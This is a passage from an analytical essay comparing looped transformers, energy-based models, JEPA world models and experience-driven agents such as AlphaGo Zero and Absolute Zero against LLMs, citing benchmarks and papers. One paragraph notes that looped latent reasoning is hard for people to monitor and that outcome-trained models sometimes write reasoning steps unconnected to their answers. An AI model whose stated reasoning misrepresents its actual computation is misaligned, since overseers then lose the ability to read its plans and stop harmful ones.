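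We wrote the energy in this example ourselves, but a network can learn one from data. Alexi Gladstone and colleagues proposed energy-based transformers in 2025. The transformer learns to assign lower energy to predictions that fit their context better, and the program improves a prediction by lowering its energy. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the hidden state of a looped network. Its model has 1.8 million weights and solved 99.9% of the Sudoku set on which HRM scored 55%, using 345 times less computation per puzzle than the next-best model. The energy also lets the program choose among several candidate answers without a separate checker.

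But a method from the 1980s does just as well on this test. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Whittington (2026) trained a version of an energy function designed by Hopfield and Tank. After 42 milliseconds of training on one processor, it solved 99.996% of the same Sudoku set. Whittington thinks energy functions are very promising for reasoning. But he calls Sudoku and maze benchmarks "trivially solvable" and warns against using them to judge whether looped models will scale, a warning that also applies to the energy models' own Sudoku scores.

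A learned energy is a kind of checker. Outside puzzles with exact rules, searching for the lowest energy could therefore find answers that score well but are wrong, as beam search did with PaLM 2.

### The claims about Kona

LeCun chairs the technical research board of Logical Intelligence, a company that sells an energy-based model called Kona. In a press release announcing his appointment, he said that "true reasoning should be formulated as an optimization problem", and the chief executive, Eve Bodnia, said that Kona showed "the first credible signs of AGI".

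The main public evidence again comes from Sudoku. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that in a public demonstration, Kona solved 96.2% of hard puzzles, taking about a third of a second each, while a group of LLMs solved 2% overall. The best LLM, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9%.

The comparison was not equal. Logical Intelligence had Kona learn Sudoku but gave the LLMs no special training. It says Kona learned the structure of the rules rather than studying solved puzzles, but that is still practice at Sudoku. The company also stopped the LLMs from running code, because they could have written a program that solves any Sudoku by trial and error. That ban is reasonable in a test of what a model can work out unaided. But the company also argues that a design which fails at Sudoku can't be trusted with industrial control systems, and the ban undermines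 that argument because an LLM in that job could run code.

Nobody outside Logical Intelligence seems to have published a test of Kona. In May, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that a different product, Aleph, had scored 100% on Verina, a benchmark for proving that programs are correct, and that the benchmark's developers had confirmed the result. But *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) describes Aleph as an agent that coordinates LLMs, Kona and other tools, so its score doesn't show how much Kona contributed, if Kona was used at all.

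### Language models that loop

Several teams have built the same kind of repetition into models that read and write ordinary text. In Coconut, by Hao and colleagues (2024), the model sometimes feeds the hidden state from its top layer back in as the next input, in place of the token a chain of thought would use. The model can therefore pass on far more than 17 bits at each step. But *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that each of these "continuous thoughts" still takes up a position in the context, so the context grows as it does with written steps.

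Looped models instead repeat some of their layers at each position, which leaves the text the same length. Geiping and colleagues trained one called Huginn, with about 3 billion weights. They randomly varied the number of repetitions between one and 64 during training so that the model would learn to work with different amounts of computation. On school and competition mathematics, it beat several open models with twice as many weights and more training data, according to The Decoder's *Huginn*. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) still describes it as a proof of concept, because the team trained only one model at that scale.

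The Ouro models, described in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had much more training, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and run all their layers up to four times per token. The models predict the next token after every pass, and a learned gate determines when to stop. Zhu and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards variety in the stopping point, because training otherwise drifts towards always using the maximum number of passes.

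With four passes, the two models matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion weights on most benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looped and ordinary networks both stored about two bits of factual information per weight, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts, for example to answer a question that requires several of them.

### Equal size and equal computation

Ouro's results are useful where memory is limited, but they don't show that looping is a better use of computation. The amount of computation depends on how often a model uses its weights, so a weight used four times counts four times, as in the formulas in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026). By this count, the two Ouro models use about as much computation as ordinary models with 5.6 and 10.4 billion weights, which is more than the models they matched. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects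 of architecture from those of training data, because other developers trained the ordinary models.

When models use equal computation, looping seems to help with reasoning but reduce knowledge. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which looped models predicted text slightly worse and knew fewer facts than ordinary models, but did as well or better on reasoning benchmarks.

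A small German study found a similar split. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports that the study's looped model, which ran 12 layers up to three times, scored 6.4% higher on mathematics than a 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation. Extra passes barely helped with everyday knowledge, which makes sense because running the weights again can't produce a fact they don't contain. When the researchers added memory banks to store more facts, the model improved on both kinds of question.

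The most careful large comparison is *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other organisations. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. This let them run the middle half of the layers twice while keeping the computation per token, the number of weights and the memory for context almost the same as in an ordinary model. Looped models with up to 54 billion weights needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text as well as ordinary ones. The advantage was largest on code and grew with the length of the text. This reduction is useful, but on its own it would make a new generation of models barely better than the last.

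The best number of passes also grows slowly. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) finds that a model of fixed size with a small training budget does best without looping. With larger budgets, the best number of passes eventually grows with computation to the power 0.24, and the best number of training tokens with computation to the power 0.76. At that rate, a hundred times more computation would call for three times as many passes and 33 times as much text.

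*Parcae* (2026) finds that the gains from adding passes after training level off predictably. Repeating layers in a model that wasn't trained to loop seems to help even less. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes dozens of attempts with two Qwen models, and none of the attempts improved accuracy by more than chance.

The Chinese company Z.ai has released a looped model, GLM-5.4. It adapted its existing GLM-5, which has 750 billion weights, to run a block of 28 layers twice. Z.ai says it started from a finished model because looped models trained from scratch had done worse than ordinary transformers with the same amount of computation, according to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*. In a trial with 30 billion weights, the adaptation added about 10% to the cost of training and clearly improved quality, most of all in mathematics, science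 and long texts. Z.ai also claims GLM-5.4 is as capable as models with two to three trillion weights, but kv.by found no independent tests or full benchmark tables to support this.

### Loops against written steps

Most of these comparisons are with ordinary models of a similar kind, so they don't show whether loops can replace a long chain of thought. In practice, developers are combining loops with written reasoning. The Ouro models that Zhu and colleagues compared with reasoning models had been trained on examples of written reasoning. GLM-5.4 also still writes out its reasoning, and kv.by lists overlong reasoning and self-checking among the model's faults.

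No published test seems to show a looped model beating a standard reasoning model on a broad range of tasks with equal computation. Such a test would give both models the same training budget, including outcome training, and the same computation for each answer. If each token takes four times as much computation in the looped model, a standard model that writes 40,000 tokens should be compared with a looped one that writes 10,000. The test should include factual questions and long practical tasks as well as mathematics, because a model that improves in one area may get worse in another.

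Outcome training could be a problem for looped models. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), methods such as GRPO have not substantially improved their reasoning. One possible reason is that GRPO needs random variation between attempts, but a typical loop is deterministic, so the model doesn't try different ways of thinking within it. The paper proposes rewarding the intermediate hidden states as well as the result.

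Looped language models such as Huginn and Ouro are also first trained to predict human text, so they test only the claim about architecture, not the one about training. Results so far suggest that repeating layers modestly improves on the standard transformer. If the standard transformer were incapable of general reasoning and looping fixed this, we would expect a much larger difference at equal computation. But companies publish little about the design of their best models, so some may already use loops.

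Loops also make a model's reasoning harder to read, a drawback that benchmarks don't measure. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that people can read a chain of thought and stop a model that plans to do harm, but nobody yet knows how to read thoughts made of thousands of numbers. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide too, since models trained on outcomes sometimes write steps that have no effect on their answers. Zhu and colleagues say that Ouro's internal steps match its final answers more closely than a chain of thought does, but a closer match doesn't show a person what the steps mean.

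## World models and agents that learn without human examples

Looped networks such as Ouro still learn first from human text. LeCun wants machines to learn mainly from video instead, and Sutton wants them to learn from the results of their own actions.

### Predicting a representation instead of a picture

Suppose a network learns to predict video of a ball rolling past a tree. The ball's path is easy to predict, but the leaves flutter at random. If each leaf pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best guess is grey (0.5), which has a squared error of 0.25. A thousand such pixels add 250 to the loss whatever the network learns. A ball covering ten pixels can add at most about 20, so the part worth learning, the ball's path, has little effect on the total.

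LeCun's proposed solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns the scene into a representation, which is a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor then uses the representation of the visible part of a video to predict the representation of a hidden part:

loss = |predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder(hidden part)|

The encoder can lower this loss by omitting the leaves from its summary. But it could also give every scene the same summary, which would make prediction perfect but useless because the summary would contain no information about the scene. Researchers call this collapse, and JEPA training always includes some way to prevent it.

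*Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), the launch statement of LeCun's company AMI Labs, grants that predicting raw data has worked astonishingly well for language. A text model can handle uncertainty by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no program can list every possible next frame of a video.

The joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) mainly changes the training objective and the data, rather than the network architecture. Meta's V-JEPA 2, the best-known example, uses transformers for both the encoder and the predictor. If a system like this reached general intelligence, it would support the claim that general intelligence requires a different kind of training, but count against the claim that it requires a different architecture.

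### How V-JEPA 2 controls a robot

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained in two stages. The encoder, with up to a billion weights, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then froze it and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor also takes the arm's movements as input, so it learns what each one leads to. The robot videos included failed attempts, and the researchers used no rewards or task labels.

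To act, the system needs a picture of the goal. It then searches for a movement:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into representations.
2. The program samples 800 possible movements, and the predictor estimates the representation that each would produce.
3. The program keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new ones near them, and repeats this ten times.
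4. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image, and the search starts again.

Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, planning one movement took four minutes and worked less well.

The researchers tested the system on arms in two labs that didn't appear in its training data, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, an older model trained to imitate robot demonstrations:

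| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Oddly, the system succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test. The tests used different goal pictures, and 20 attempts per task is a small sample.

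For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also supplied two pictures of intermediate stages, so people did part of the planning. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked well. They say that the predictor's errors accumulate over several steps, and LeCun makes the same criticism of LLMs.

### JEPA in 2026

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether such world models improve predictably with scale, as LLMs do. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as the models grew, and a curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the results of the two largest well.

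New abilities appeared in a sensible order as training increased. In simulation, models learned to move the arm to a target with about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and to carry an object with three times as many. Learning to push an object towards a target took about 10²² operations.

At first, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at reaching around an obstacle. The researchers then trained the models to predict ten steps ahead, instead of two, from their own predictions, and performance began to improve with model size. Training can therefore reduce the build-up of errors in a world model, much as it can in an LLM.

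But Zholus and colleagues say their models are already close to the limit of their data, and that further progress will probably need more varied recordings of robots acting. Although video of the world is plentiful, only about 6,700 hours of their recordings included the robot's actions.

Planning far ahead is also hard because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes LeCun and others at AMI Labs, addresses this by stacking several world models. Each level takes steps twice as long as those of the level below and makes its own, more abstract summary of the scene. The top level plans a rough route, and each level below turns part of it into smaller steps.

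They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The higher levels discarded the robot's leg positions, which change quickly, but kept its location. The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. When all levels had to share one kind of summary, the three-level system did only about half as well. It also did poorly on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. For real robots, they only compared the method's plans with video recordings and did not move a robot.

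AMI Labs is at an early stage. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and set up the company in Paris the next month. It had twelve employees when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to heise's *World model instead of LLM*. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* found that by August the company had published theoretical papers but no model or product. LeCun told the BBC in July that the company would refine its model until the end of the year and that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027. The FutureSearch forecaster, who admits to believing in LLMs, expects a first public release around May 2028.

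### What AlphaGo Zero showed

The best evidence for learning without human examples comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing itself. It beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random weights and trained without human games.

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner. The loss for moves has the same form as the loss for text, with the search's choices in place of the next word a person wrote. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by a kind of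 imitation, copying the results of its own search.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0. That version had an older network design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human games. A better comparison is AlphaGo Master, which had the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started with human games and used some hand-made features. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

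The result fits Sutton's view that human knowledge eventually hinders progress, although the hand-made features may have contributed. But Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting with human games didn't limit it to human ability, even if it made Master somewhat weaker in the end.

Go also has three properties that make learning from scratch much easier:

- **The rules are known.** The search can calculate exactly what position each move leads to. In the interview published by Sequoia Capital, Sutton says this is why AlphaGo and mathematical proof were possible, and that learning a model of the world is the harder problem.
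- **Simulation is cheap.** At an hour per game, 4.9 million games would take about 560 years of continuous play.
- **Every game has a clear winner.** Even two players who move at random produce a win and a loss, so the network has something to learn from at the start.

The last property is the most important difference from language, where an untrained network would practically never earn a reward.

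DeepMind's later work supports both sides. AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go "from nothing but the rules" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). But AlphaStar, which mastered the video game StarCraft II in 2019, started by imitating human games. Like these board games, StarCraft has a winner and can run on a computer, but it offers so many possible actions that random play rarely leads to a good strategy.

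### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, and Sutton set out a general version of the idea in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that agents will need to learn mostly from their own experience. Such agents would:

- learn over months or years instead of in separate conversations
- act through sensors, software and machines as well as text
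- get rewards from measured results instead of human judgments of their answers
- plan by predicting what their actions will do to the world

For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. The user would still choose the goal, and their feedback would adjust which measurements count towards the reward.

Silver and Sutton also argue that a model trained on human reasoning inherits human mistakes. A model trained on the writings of 300 years ago might reason in terms of Newton's mechanics, and would need experiments to go beyond it. This is a good reason to let models test their ideas, but a model can learn from old texts first and then do experiments, as physicists did.

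Slow feedback is a bigger problem. A sleep assistant gets one result per user each night, so collecting 4.9 million results from one user would take over 13,000 years. With 100,000 users it would take 49 nights, but people differ more than games of Go do. Measured rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. For example, an agent rewarded for a lower heart rate might discourage exercise. User feedback could correct this, but the reward would then depend partly on human judgment again.

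One of their own examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by humans, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This shows how far experience can extend human data, but not that the system could have succeeded without those human proofs.

### OaK and Oak Lab

Sutton's design for such an agent is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "go to the airport". The agent repeats a cycle:

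1. It invents features that describe its situation, and identifies the most useful ones.
2. It sets itself the task of bringing about each of those features, and learns an option for doing so.
3. It learns to predict where each option leads.
4. It plans with these predictions, and keeps the features and options that prove useful.

In the Sequoia interview, Sutton uses air travel to illustrate the range of knowledge he wants one system to handle, from tiny movements to whole journeys. Someone planning a trip to another city can think about going to the airport, flying and taking a taxi, but planning every muscle movement would be hopeless.

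Sutton also says there that nobody in the field has learned a model of the world and then planned with it, though he allows that there may be counterexamples. V-JEPA 2 and DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which learned to play Go and chess without a built-in model of the rules, are both counterexamples. Javed, his co-founder, makes the narrower claim that nobody has done this with a system that discovers its own abstractions. H-JEPA is a partial counterexample even to this claim, because its higher levels learn what to ignore. But people chose the number of levels and the length of each step, while an OaK agent would have to find its own useful subtasks.

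OaK is still a plan, and it depends on Sutton's unfinished work on continual learning. Oak Lab, the company he founded with Javed, eventually wants to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology but could become possible in five to ten years.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has more money but hasn't demonstrated more. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation and aims to create superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It has also hired three researchers who worked on AlphaStar and chosen Google Cloud to supply its computing power. In June, Stanciuc said it had no product. The funding shows that investors trust Silver's record, which he built mostly on games with known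 rules.

### A model that invents its own problems

Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed objects that people still have to decide which data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, like a bat, he says, engineers would have to understand the problem before they could generate the right data, whereas a drone that learned from experience could work it out by flying.

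In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an LLM invents short programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever one is missing. A computer runs the code to check the answer.

The model also earns a reward for inventing puzzles of the right difficulty. If it never or always solves a puzzle, the reward is 0. Otherwise the reward is:

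1 − share of attempts that succeed

A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts therefore gives a reward of 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight gives 0.125. This pushes the model towards problems it can only just solve, which are the kind that help outcome training add abilities.

A version with 7 billion weights did slightly better on average in mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-made problems. But the "zero" refers only to this last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues started with models that had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so it would have no puzzles to learn from.

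The average gain also rose with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 points with 14 billion. This suggests that practice on self-made puzzles builds on what a model has already learned. All of these were Qwen models, which can improve even when the rewards are random, so the puzzles may not account for all of the gain.

*Absolute Zero* is good evidence that outcome training can work without human-made problems, but it doesn't support the strong training claim. People also chose Python, which, much like Go, provides exact rules, clear results and simulation that takes little compute.

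### Robots and driverless cars

LeCun's main evidence against LLMs is that machines are still bad at physical tasks. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that no robot can do a new task without training and that nobody has built a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person can. He added that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports these remarks, citing the Korea Herald.

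LeCun is right about the gap, but it isn't specific to LLMs. Most self-driving systems weren't built as LLMs, and no world model has produced a Level 5 car either. The teenager has also had about 17 years of practice at seeing and moving.

LeCun would agree about the practice, since he thinks children learn how the world works by watching it. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argues that a child learns more about the world this way than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 learned from over 60 times that many hours of video and then grasped a box in a quarter of its attempts. A poor camera and little robot data held it back, but watching a lot of video clearly isn't enough with this method. Children also pick things up and drop them, which is closer to what Sutton recommends.

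The rival approach in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which starts from a language model that has also learned from images and then learns to output movements, mostly by imitating demonstrations. Zholus and colleagues ran two of these, π0-FAST and π0.5, on the same type of real robot as their own model:

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
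| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

They warn that the results aren't directly comparable, because the models were trained differently and given different kinds of instruction. π0.5 scored 0% on lifting, probably because its training data rarely uses the word "lift". It must be able to grasp and lift objects, since it has to do both before it can place them. RoboJEPA has no trouble with wording but did worse on the longest task.

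Other comparisons are also mixed. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) compares a robot controller built on V-JEPA with Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model. The V-JEPA controller put a can in a drawer and closed the drawer 86% of the time, against 13% for GR00T, but moved objects from a placemat to a bowl 44% of the time, against 58% for GR00T.

*JEPA-ICL* (2026) reports that its system succeeded on 81% of attempts at familiar tasks, 6.5 percentage points more than GR00T. But the system received a video of a person doing the task, while GR00T received only a caption. The video raised the system's success rate on such tasks by about eight points, so it could explain the whole lead.

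The approaches can also be combined. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) adds a JEPA world model to a vision-language-action model. In a real-world test of picking up a banana, it and π0.5 both succeeded about half the time, but after a failed grasp VLA-JEPA opened the gripper and tried again, while π0.5 didn't. The robot demonstrations contained no second attempts, but VLA-JEPA was also trained on videos of people making them, so it still relied on human examples to fill the gap.

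These results suggest that starting from a language model isn't a serious handicap in robotics, since such models do about as well as the alternatives. The results also support the weak training claim, because text alone didn't teach these models to move a robot arm.

### What a fair comparison would need

No published test seems to compare a JEPA system, or an agent that learned only from experience, with a leading reasoning model on a broad range of tasks. FutureSearch describes the existing world-model results as progress rather than wins in direct comparisons. It gives a 15% chance that a world model from AMI Labs will beat the best LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028.

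It is hard to find tasks that both kinds of system can attempt. V-JEPA 2 can't read a mathematics problem without an added language model, and a reasoning model has no built-in way to control a robot arm. Unfamiliar games like those in ARC-AGI-3 would be a reasonable test for both, because they provide images and actions but no written rules. A JEPA planner would still need a way to discover the goal, since the games don't provide a picture of the winning position.

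Both systems would need the same information about the goal, the same number of practice attempts and the same computation for each decision. The researchers would also have to report all the data each system had already learned from, including text, video and robot recordings, and run far more than ten attempts per task.

A test of the training claim would need tighter control. Researchers could start with two transformers of the same size and use equal computation to train one on text and images and the other only on video. Both would then get the same robot data and outcome training. If the model without text learned new physical tasks faster, LeCun would have direct evidence that text is the wrong place to start, at least for robots. To support a claim about general reasoning, the model without text would also have to do well on problems that don't involve moving objects.
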